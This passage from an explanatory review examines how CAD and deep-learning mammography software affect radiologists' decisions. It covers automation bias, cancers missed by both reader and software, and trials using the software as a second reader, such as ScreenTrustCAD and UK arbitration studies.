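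Povyakalo and colleagues also found no significant effect when they looked separately at the cancers the software had missed. Their result is a reason to test whether skilled readers perform worse with CAD, but it is not good evidence that these readers miss cancers because the software did not mark them.

*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* reports a similar pattern in another experiment, with 20 readers. Prompts raised sensitivity for masses from 63% to 68% in a group of 13 readers, while the other seven had a sensitivity of 74% without prompts and about 73% with them. Readers within each group differed from one another by far more than these changes, so the experiment is only weak support for the pattern.

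### Shared difficulty in the 50-reader trial

Povyakalo and colleagues' figures for easy and difficult cancers can also be used to estimate how often an unprompted reader misses the same cancers as the software. The table covers the 44 less able readers, and its shared misses are calculated by assuming that, within each class (easy or difficult), the reader and the software miss cancers independently.

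| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Missed by the reader without prompts | 10.2% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| Missed by the software | 17.8% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Missed by both | 1.8% | 51.9% | 14.3% |

If difficulty played no part, the reader and the software would both miss 25.3% × 31.7% = 8% of the cancers. With the two difficulty classes, they would both miss 0.75 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 51.9%, or about 14%. The 6-point difference is the covariance described earlier, and it arises even if the software does not influence the reader.

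The team defined difficult cancers as those that at least half the readers missed, which partly explains the contrast in the reader's row but not the one in the software's row. The software missed 11 of the 15 difficult cancers and only 8 of the 45 easy ones.

There is some doubt about these counts because the software marks 41 of the 60 cancers in this table, but the same paper gives 45 elsewhere. The decision counts from 2005 support 45 and also allow a direct check without difficulty classes.

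When reading without prompts, the readers made the 427 errors on cancers the software also missed, which were 14.3% of their decisions about cancers. If readers and software had missed cancers independently, the share would have been 6.2%. When the same readers could see the prompts, it was 14.9%. In this trial, therefore, the difficulty of some cancers for both readers and software added about 8 percentage points to the shared misses, and the influence of the prompts added 0.6.

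*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* provides similar evidence from the experiment with 31 interval cancers described in the previous section. The software marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered clear misses, which a person would also have found on a second look, but only 5 of the 20 that showed minimal signs.

Studies in which every reader uses the software cannot make this separation. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* covers 315 women with cancer and 861 without, and reports a strong link between prompts and recalls in both groups. This link does not show that the prompts influenced the readers.

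### How a missing prompt can lead to a missed cancer

Psychologists studied this kind of error in aviation before it came up in mammography. In laboratory experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored simulated flight instruments with an automated aid. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable, but they often failed to respond to an event when the aid did not alert them to it. Skitka's team called this an error of omission and attributed it to reduced vigilance.

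In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue that carelessness is only one possible reason readers miss cancers the software did not prompt. A reader may stop searching early because she has learned that mammograms without prompts are usually normal. She may also dismiss a cancer she has seen because it has no prompt, or raise her threshold for recall.

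False prompts can also cause a reader to miss an unmarked cancer, even if she distrusts the software completely. Checking several of them leaves her less time and attention for the rest of the mammogram.

These explanations make different predictions. If readers end the search early, they should look at less of the image. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tested this in 2012 by tracking the eyes of people without medical training as they searched noisy images for a target. People whose software marked most of the targets looked at less of each image and missed more of the unmarked targets than people who worked without it. In a second experiment, where the marks helped people identify targets rather than locate them, people again searched less of the image but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets.

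Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) examined whether merely expecting prompts has this effect, as if the software were a safety net. Volunteers searched artificial images for clusters of bright specks, first without prompts and then with them. They covered less of the image in this first search than when no prompts were to follow. Yet they found about as many of the clusters the software failed to mark as they did without the software. A less thorough search does not always lead to more misses, perhaps because people skip the areas where a target is least likely, or because they search again once the prompts appear.

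The result supports the earlier concern that a reader who expects prompts may search less carefully in her initial reading, even if she follows the rule of completing it before she looks at the prompts.

Laboratory volunteers lack a radiologist's training and responsibility for patients, and they usually see far more targets than radiologists do. Melina Kunar addressed the last difference by making cancers rare in her experiments. Correct prompts helped participants find cancers, but when the software failed to mark a cancer, they missed it more often than they did without the software. The effect therefore also occurs when targets are rare.

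There is less direct evidence of early stopping among trained readers. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, one group's average reading time for the set fell from 127 to 104 minutes with prompts. The readers might have searched less, or the prompts might have led them more quickly to features they would have found anyway. Alberdi and colleagues found no evidence in the British studies that readers had paid less attention to mammograms without prompts, though these studies did not track eye movements.

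Readers in the study used both prompts and the absence of prompts to judge features they had already seen. One reader, thinking aloud about a woman with dense breasts, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", but that she would now probably recall the woman. Over time, readers also formed expectations about what the software would mark, and they often dismissed prompts they had expected.

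Readers marked fewer of the cancers that the software did not prompt. If they had only become less suspicious of these cancers, they should have kept marking them but given them lower scores. They may have overlooked more features, or noticed them and dismissed them without recording anything. The marks on individual features therefore cannot fully separate errors in searching from errors in judging.

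The evidence is mixed on whether prompts make readers generally more reluctant to recall women. In the 2004 experiment, readers with prompts recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer. In the experiment with 31 interval cancers, all 19 radiologists recalled more women when they had prompts, and 17 found more of the cancers, although the software had marked only about half. Any effect on a reader's general threshold for recall seems to depend on the setting.

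Two American experiments support the view that wrong output misleads trained readers. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, Zheng (2001) varied the accuracy of the prompts and found that radiologists missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas when the prompts were less accurate. Stephen Taplin's team selected 341 mammograms from more than 56,000 screening examinations. According to Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for a visible lesion if the software had not marked it than if they read without the software.

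Together with the British data on individual features, these experiments make it likely that this kind of influence is real. Its size in routine screening is unknown, because no study has followed trained readers over years of using the software and recorded which cancers the software missed.

### Reducing the reader's dependence on prompts

The remedy depends on the cause. Making readers record their findings before they see the prompts should discourage them from dismissing a feature because it has no prompt. But Alberdi and colleagues point out that this extra step could add to the time pressure that makes readers cut a search short, and that it may not help if the main cause is a raised threshold for recall.

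Alberdi and colleagues (2005) suggest that programmes could occasionally add test mammograms with wrong software output to the normal workload. This would remind readers of the kinds of cancer the software misses, which they would otherwise see too rarely to learn from. The software could also leave out prompts on features that readers have already marked, so that they have fewer to check.

None of these measures would reduce shared difficulty, which accounted for most of the excess shared misses in the British trial. The software would have to find different cancers to do that. If it marked all 15 of the difficult cancers in the table above but missed 11 more of the easy ones, its sensitivity would stay at 68%, but the share of cancers missed by both the software and an unaided reader would fall from about 14% to 3%. The reader would still have to act on the new prompts, and readers in the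 trial dismissed 12% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly.

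## Showing deep-learning results to the reader

Programmers chose the features that CAD software looked for. Deep-learning software learns its features from examples, and it scores both the whole examination and each spot it marks.

### How the software arrives at a score

A deep-learning program is a network of adjustable numbers, often millions of them, arranged in layers. The first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and bright specks, and each later layer combines the patterns from the one before. The last layer produces a score. To train the network, developers feed it mammograms whose outcomes they know from a biopsy or from years of follow-up without cancer. After each batch, they adjust every number slightly in the direction that would have brought the scores closer to the outcomes. After many rounds, cancers tend to get high scores and normal mammograms low ones.

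A deep-learning network can in principle use signs that no radiologist has described. But human readers found most of the cancers that developers can train it on, so it may tend to miss the cancers that readers miss.

Lunit's Insight MMG gives each suspicious spot on a mammogram a score from 0 to 100. It shows the reader a coloured mark on any spot that scores 10 or more, and the highest score for each breast below the images. The highest score in any of the four images becomes the score for the examination. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested the software on old Swedish screening mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. For a yes-or-no result, they used a threshold of 40, which an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist.

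At that threshold, the software flagged 261 of 379 women with cancer (69%) and 15 of 379 healthy women (4%). By comparison, CAD placed at least one false prompt on most normal mammograms. The table applies the Swedish rates to the earlier example of 10,000 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 40 or more | 83 | 391 | 474 | 17.5% |
| Score below 40 | 37 | 9,489 | 9,526 | 0.4% |
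| All women | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 | 1.2% |

About 17.5% of women flagged with a score of 40 or more have cancer (the score itself is not a probability), whereas a CAD prompt raised the chance only to 1.5%. A low score is no more reassuring than a mammogram without CAD prompts, since about 0.4% of the women have cancer in both cases. But about 95% of women now get a low score, and this group includes 37 of the 120 cancers. In the CAD example, 30% of women had no prompts, and that group included 12 of the cancers. Part of this difference comes from the low threshold that CAD makers chose.

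A reader has good reason to trust software this accurate, but the accuracy also makes its errors hard to notice, because a missed cancer occurs only once in about 270 examinations and many of those cancers show no visible sign. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an editorial by Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, who says that even experienced radiologists used to good software might not notice when an update makes it worse.

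### Radiologists given wrong categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known experiment on this problem in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (almost certainly cancer), and showed them made-up suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

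| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category, an inexperienced radiologist typically chose the correct one two or three times and a very experienced radiologist five or six times. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's news release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

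The drops of 37 to 60 points overstate the harm from wrong advice because they are measured against readings with correct advice rather than unaided readings. Radiologists often disagree about exact categories. In Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), ten Romanian residents (doctors training in radiology) chose the same category as a panel of experts in only 46.6% of unaided readings. If the inexperienced German radiologists would have done about as well alone, correct advice helped them roughly as much as wrong advice hurt them.

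The setting was also artificial. Thirty percent of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a screening service would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers. A wrong category also does not always change what happens to the woman, who is sent home whether the radiologist chooses category 1 or 2. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists of all experience levels, but not how many cancers they would miss in screening.

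Its average also mixes two kinds of error. A reader can follow a wrong alarm and suspect cancer in a healthy woman, which the assessment clinic can still correct, or accept a wrong all-clear and send a woman home with an undetected cancer. Dratsch and colleagues found that experience clearly helped with wrong alarms. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the team's measure of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

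### Cancers the software left unmarked

Fewer studies have tested wrong all-clears with real software. In Taib, Partridge and colleagues' *Automation bias in action* (2026), ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. The team deliberately included 14 cases in which the software had missed the cancer and another 14 in which it had raised a false alarm.

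For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (10 cancers) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it. The 39% happens to match the figure from the 2004 experiment with CAD. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience.

The readers did better on the false alarms with the software, correctly passing 39% of these healthy women compared with 21% without it. Although the software had marked something on every one of these mammograms, the marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers that a feature was not very suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled the woman for a harmless feature when they read alone, but only two would have done so with the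 software.

The readers therefore recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. As in the 2004 experiment, a general reluctance to recall could explain part of the fall in sensitivity. It probably does not explain all of it, because the odds of recall, based on the medians, fell by about 74% for the missed cancers and about 58% for the false alarms. Every reader used the software in the second round, so its effect cannot be separated from that of seeing the mammograms again.

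Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eyes to see whether they had searched less. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the software and 0.47 without it. Hall reports that the team took this as a sign that readers had searched less and so left cancers undetected. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to account for a loss of 32 percentage points. An average over the whole image also does not show whether a reader looked at the cancer. Some readers may have seen it but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

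Lowering the threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked but increase reading time. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Readers moving towards the software's threshold

The Swedish study had a more natural mix of software errors because Al-Bazzaz and colleagues chose women at random from those with and without cancer and did not select cases on which the software had failed. Three radiologists double read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, they repeated the process with the software's marks and scores in view.

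| | Cancers recalled, out of 379 | Healthy women not recalled, out of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, 2010–2013 | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Study radiologists without software | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Study radiologists with software | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |
| Software alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) |

Even without the software, the study radiologists recalled far more women, with and without cancer, than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold without realising it. Evans and colleagues found the same effect of prevalence in an American clinic, and here it appeared in double reading. With the software, whose threshold suited ordinary screening, the radiologists recalled fewer women, though still more than the original readers had.

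With the software, the readers missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. Detection fell more for small tumours. The number of invasive cancers found fell from 134 to 119 for those up to 15 mm, and from 134 to 128 for larger ones. The average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13.

Almost all of the software's influence on the readers came from its all-clears. After seeing its output, the first and second readers together withdrew 168 suspicions and added only six. Of the withdrawals, 111 were correct because the woman did not have cancer, and 57 were wrong because she did. Some women may be counted twice, since both readers could withdraw a suspicion about the same woman. Nearly all the withdrawn suspicions were about features that the reader had placed in BI-RADS category 3, where she was least sure.

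Readers withdrew suspicion more often for distorted tissue than for calcifications. The first reader did so in 29% of examinations with distortion and the second in 17%, while each did so in 8% of examinations with calcifications. Most of the withdrawals for distortion were correct. But despite these conspicuous signs, the two readers wrongly dismissed 10 examinations with cancer and distortion, and 12 with cancer and calcifications.

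These figures also set a lower limit on how many of the cancers missed by the software the radiologists caught. The software missed 118 cancers. When the radiologists could see its output, they recalled 284 cancers, 23 more than the software had flagged, so they caught at least 23 of the 118 (19%). Without the output, they caught at least 46 (39%). The true shares are higher if the radiologists dismissed any cancers that the software had flagged.

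The design has the same weakness as the English one, because every reading with the software came second. Two of the three radiologists also co-wrote the study, and none of the three could see a woman's earlier mammograms.

### Residents and reassurance

Residents have less experience to weigh against the software's results. The ten residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study had spent 3 to 12 months in breast imaging. They first assessed 223 breasts on their own, then reassessed them four weeks later, when they could see the software's results and their own earlier answers.

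| Software's result | Readings | Category raised | Category lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 1,460 | 12 | 67 |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 | 16 |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 | 3 |

The changes mostly agreed with the software's result, and overall they brought the residents closer to the experts. Of the cases that the experts considered suspicious (BI-RADS category 4 or 5), the residents placed 72.0% in those categories before they saw the software's result and 82.3% afterwards. Agreement on the less suspicious cases stayed at about 94%. However, the study compared the residents' assessments with the experts' opinion, not with biopsy results, and no group of residents reassessed the images without the software.

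The residents also became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 271 of these they gave trust in the software as the reason. That trust was sometimes misplaced in principle, because the software's negative results were based only on the ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had the tomosynthesis slices.

A Turkish experiment deliberately included wrong all-clears, though it used written cases instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented cases, each with an estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw the right estimate and half saw a wrong one.

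For the cancers, residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 92% of decisions when the risk estimate was correct, but in only 48% when it was wrong. More advanced residents, who had all completed a breast radiology rotation, chose correctly in 88% of decisions with a correct estimate and 96% with a wrong one. Each percentage comes from only 25 decisions. The written reports described every feature, so no resident could overlook a cancer. The experiment shows that a low risk estimate can change what junior doctors do about a finding they already know about.

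### Studies in which readers did better

Software that is right most of the time should help radiologists on average, and several studies have found that it does. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes an experiment led by Jessie Gommers of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Twelve radiologists read 150 examinations, half of which showed cancer, both alone and with the Transpara software. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, was 4% higher with the software (Hall, 2025). Sensitivity and specificity did not clearly change, so the software may have mostly helped the radiologists rank examinations by suspicion, with little effect on recalls.

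Eye tracking showed that the radiologists spent longer on the areas that contained a cancer when they had the software's help. Gommers thinks that low scores reassured them and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. That saves effort when the score is right, but it could also lead a reader to miss a cancer with a low score. Gommers acknowledged that readers could rely too much on wrong suggestions but considered the risk fairly low because the software performs as well as radiologists. But software that performs as well as one radiologist also misses cancers about as often, and the purpose of a second check is to catch missed cancers.

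The largest study of readers with this kind of support took place at 12 screening sites in Germany between 2021 and 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a design in which two radiologists read every examination and a consensus conference reviewed any that either of them considered suspicious. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the study covered 463,094 women. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. The investigators did not assign women to the software at random, but a randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, also found more cancers with software support.

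These gains are compatible with the losses in the experiments. Suppose a reader working alone finds 28% of the cancers that the software misses, just as Copenhagen's second readers found 28% of the cancers their colleagues had missed. She would find about 10 of the 37 cancers that the software misses per 10,000 women. If the software's all-clear lowered her detection by the same proportion as in the English experiment, she would miss about five of those 10. The German detection rates differ by 10 cancers per 10,000 women, a figure that already includes any such loss. A programme could therefore find more cancers overall while its readers caught fewer of the software's misses, and the change would not be visible in its detection rate.

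In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how doctors work with AI, Sánchez (2026) notes that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials and the evidence of harm comes from small experiments. He warns against taking this as proof of safety, because investigators rarely make trials large enough to measure harm.

### Whether experience, explanations or timing helps

Experience helps in most of these studies, but least reliably when the software wrongly gives an all-clear. The very experienced German radiologists resisted wrong alarms well, and the advanced Turkish residents resisted wrong estimates of both kinds. The English readers, who had far more experience than those residents and were reading real images, still lost nearly half of their detections when the software missed a cancer. Doctors reading a mammogram must find the abnormality before deciding what to do about it, whereas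 a written case gives them the finding.

The evidence on explanations conflicts. In Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues' *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), 92 radiologists assessed 15 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some also saw a heatmap (a coloured overlay that supposedly showed which areas the software considered suspicious), and others saw the suggestion, a heatmap and a list of the features behind the suggestion. In a second experiment, some of the radiologists watched a video about the strengths of AI, its weaknesses or both. All groups tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, and neither the explanations nor the videos made much difference.

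A more recent Italian experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, found a large benefit from heatmaps. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms in three successive rounds: alone, with AI, and with AI and heatmaps (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*). *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), the team's paper, reports automation bias in 36.1% of the cases in which the researchers had deliberately made the AI's output wrong, and in about 17% when the radiologists also had heatmaps. But the heatmaps always came in the third round, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and had more practice with the software. The experiment also had only two radiologists at each level of experience, so the result is better treated as a reason for a larger trial.

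Heatmaps are also more useful for recognising false alarms than missed cancers. A reader can look at the coloured area and decide that it is harmless. If the software has missed a cancer, the heatmap doesn't mark it and may draw her attention elsewhere.

None of these experiments compared showing the same output early with showing it late. The argument for showing it late is that the radiologist can complete her usual search first, as *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* explains for chest X-rays. Gommers's team is now testing whether readers do better when they see the software's output at once or only on request. Having to request the output does not by itself prevent bias. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi's experiments saw each suggestion only after clicking a button, and they still followed the wrong ones.

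Recording a first opinion may help more. The Romanian residents, who could see their earlier answers, lowered 67 (9%) of their 722 readings in BI-RADS category 3 or above to category 1 or 2. The two Swedish readers, who started afresh, withdrew 21% and 41% of their suspicions. The readers, images and software all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A programme could go further and, as the makers of CAD intended, forbid readers to withdraw a recorded suspicion because of a low score. In the Swedish study, this rule would have kept the 57 correct suspicions that readers withdrew, but also the 111 false ones. In ordinary screening, where only about one woman in 80 has cancer, it would keep many more false alarms for each correct suspicion, and the programme would have to resolve them through consensus or arbitration.

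## Using deep-learning software as a separate second reader

A programme can also hide the software's output from the human reader and treat its score as a second reading. The software then replaces one of the two people in double reading.

### How the arrangement works

1. A reader looks at the mammogram without seeing the software's result and records whether she would recall the woman.
2. The software scores the same images. A score above a threshold that the programme has chosen in advance counts as a flag.
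3. If neither the reader nor the software flags the examination, the woman receives a normal result.
4. If they disagree, the examination goes to arbitration, usually by two people who can see both results and the software's marks. Some programmes also review examinations that both have flagged.

Hiding the software's result from the first reader prevents it from influencing that reading, but the reader and the software can still make errors on the same difficult mammograms. The result can also influence decisions at arbitration, where people may follow a wrong flag or dismiss a correct one because no human reader saw anything suspicious.

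Suppose 1,000 screened women have cancer, and the reader flags 750 of them. The software flags 600 of those 750, but only 100 of the 250 the reader missed. That is 80% of the cancers she found and 40% of those she missed, or 70% overall. If the software's misses had been independent of hers, it would have caught 70% of the 250, or 175.

Together, the reader and the software have flagged 850 of the 1,000 cancers. If the arbitrators recall 60% of the 100 women with cancer whom only the software flagged, the number of cancers found falls to 810. If they also overrule the reader on 10% of the 150 cancers that only she flagged, it falls to 795. The other 205 women with cancer are not recalled. Neither check flagged 150 of them, and the arbitrators dismissed the remaining 55. More sensitive software could reduce the 150 but not the 55.

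### ScreenTrustCAD

The main prospective test of this arrangement took place at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every examination, and neither radiologist saw the other's decision or the software's. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with access to the software's score and marks, and decided whether to recall the woman. The hospital's 11 radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience. Lunit helped fund the trial.

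Because all three readings were available for every woman, the team could work out what each combination would have found.

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and software | Software alone | Two radiologists and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for discussion | 7.4% | 8.9% | 5.7% | 10.8% |
| Women recalled | 2.9% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
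| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 15% | 17% | 29% | 16% |

One radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0 to 9%) and recalled slightly fewer women. The software alone flagged 19 cancers and the second radiologist alone flagged eight, for a net gain of 11. In all 19 cases, the software marked the place where a biopsy later confirmed the cancer. But only 11 of the 19 were invasive, compared with about three-quarters of all the cancers in the trial, so the software's extra detections may include more overdiagnosis.

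For the "software alone" figures, two radiologists still discussed every woman the software flagged, so the figures do not measure screening without people.

The trial also differed from an ordinary programme in ways that could have affected the comparison. The software and the second radiologist flagged some women whom the first radiologist did not. In a programme without a second radiologist, only the software would have flagged these women, and the people discussing them would have had less reason to recall them. Their cancers nevertheless count in the trial as detections by the first radiologist paired with the software. A later analysis of the trial found 61 cancers that the software and exactly one radiologist had flagged. If each radiologist flagged about half of these, the first did not flag about 30. The pair's advantage would disappear if the discussion had dismissed 11 of those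 30.

There is also a bias in the other direction. When only the software had flagged a woman, the radiologists discussing her case knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think knowing this "nudged" them towards a negative decision and made the software look less useful than it is. In an ordinary programme, only one colleague would have passed the mammogram. It is unclear which bias is larger.

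### What the consensus discussion did with each kind of flag

In 2025, the same team (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) published a closer analysis of these discussions, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*. It covered 54,991 women and sorted the examinations by which readers had flagged them.

| Who flagged the examination | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
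|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists and the software | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The radiologists who discussed flagged cases were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the software. But among the women they recalled, those flagged only by the software were over six times as likely to have cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a ratio of about four for invasive cancers alone (13% against 3%).

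The figures don't prove that the radiologists should have recalled more of the women whom only the software flagged. The radiologists presumably recalled the 86 whose mammograms looked most suspicious, and the share with cancer among the other 1,800 may have been far lower. The low recall rate also doesn't necessarily mean that the radiologists distrusted the software. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the team's caution that these mammograms may have shown signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

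The third row has the stronger evidence of deference to colleagues. When two radiologists had flagged an examination and the software had not, the discussion led to 360 recalls, and 351 of those women did not have cancer. The discussing radiologists could see that the software had found nothing, but they still recalled more than half the women, which is the opposite of automation bias.

The trial's planned follow-up of interval cancers will show how many of the dismissed women had cancer, but it cannot show whether replacing a radiologist changes the interval cancer rate, because every woman had all three readings.

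An experiment in Strasbourg tested whether radiologists treat the software's opinion differently from a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, with marks that came either from software or from another radiologist. The marks looked identical, and the team disclosed their source for half the cases. The odds that the radiologists would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if it came from the software. They corrected 19.1% of wrong first opinions when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not.

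Most of the difference came from the software's false alarms. Some of these may have been easier to recognise as false, for example because they marked large benign calcifications, so the result does not show that the radiologists distrusted marks because they came from software. The radiologists also dismissed 13 correct marks by the software. About 40% of the women in the experiment had cancer, and the radiologists saw the marks while reading, so the experiment resembles arbitration more than a separate first reading.

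### Arbitration in the British National Health Service

A larger study of arbitration, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used mammograms from 45,602 women at two screening centres in London. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, combined the first reader's recorded decision with either the second reader's recorded decision or the result of Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the 8,732 examinations that would have gone to arbitration under the centres' rules. They could see the software's marks but not its scores.

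After arbitration, the recall rate was 3.9% with the software as second reader and 4.2% with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference well within the margin of error. These sensitivities are low because Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted every cancer, including those found at the next routine screen. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

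| | All cancers | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and software: flagged | Person and software: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Found at the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the person and the software had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the two people had; after arbitration, the difference was nine. For the later cancers (the second and third rows), the arbitrators recalled only 31 (25%) of the 124 women whom the person or the software had flagged, much lower than the 60% in the invented example.

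The first row could not have favoured the software, because a cancer counts as found at the original screen only if one of the two original readers flagged it. Two people therefore score 352 out of 352 by definition. The row also gives reason to doubt how closely the study resembles real arbitration. The centres had recalled all 352 women, but the study's arbitrators, whose decisions did not affect anyone's care, dismissed 26 of them in the two-person arrangement.

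Warren and colleagues studied 93 women with cancer whom the software had flagged but the arbitrators had not recalled. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screen. The team knew the cancer's position for 84 of the women.

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and at least one other place | 20 |
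| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

The arbitrators had good grounds to dismiss the 36 wrong marks, which were not on the cancer. Even in the other cases, the right decision was hard to recognise. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all the women whose examinations went to arbitration with the software. The software does not use earlier images, but an arbitrator who saw that the marked spot had not changed in three years could reasonably take it to be harmless. The arbitrators also had no score to distinguish a strong suspicion from a weak one. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" the software, and 12 thought it flagged too many calcifications.

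They also corrected many of its mistakes. The software had flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and the arbitrators rightly sent 2,307 of them home.

Matias and Shetty (2026), both of Google, write in *How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, a statement on the research, that AI could detect 25% of the interval cancers that conventional screening had missed. The arbitration study's findings change the meaning of this common claim. The software flagged 27% of the women who had interval cancers, but it marked the right place in only 16%. Some of its flags were probably coincidences, because it also marked something on 7% of mammograms from women without cancer. After arbitration, the person and the software together had found 9% of the interval cancers, compared with 6% for two people.

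An arbitrator also cannot confirm a cancer that has no visible sign on the mammogram. In Subelack, Morant and colleagues' *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Swiss radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 82 cases, even in hindsight. If software correctly flags such a mammogram, an arbitrator who checks the marked place will see only normal tissue, and her only reason to recall the woman will be the software's flag.

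Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbitrators the software's confidence in each mark and the type of feature it detected, and training the software to use earlier mammograms. Another option is to recall women with very high scores without arbitration. This would prevent arbitrators from dismissing the cancers that are clearest to the software, but probably few of the subtle interval cancers, which are less likely to score highly.

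### Whether people and software miss the same cancers

Prospective studies in which people and software read separately give the best evidence of how much their findings overlap. In Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues' *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists and the Transpara software read mammograms from 15,356 German women. As in ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could see the software's results only at the consensus meeting.

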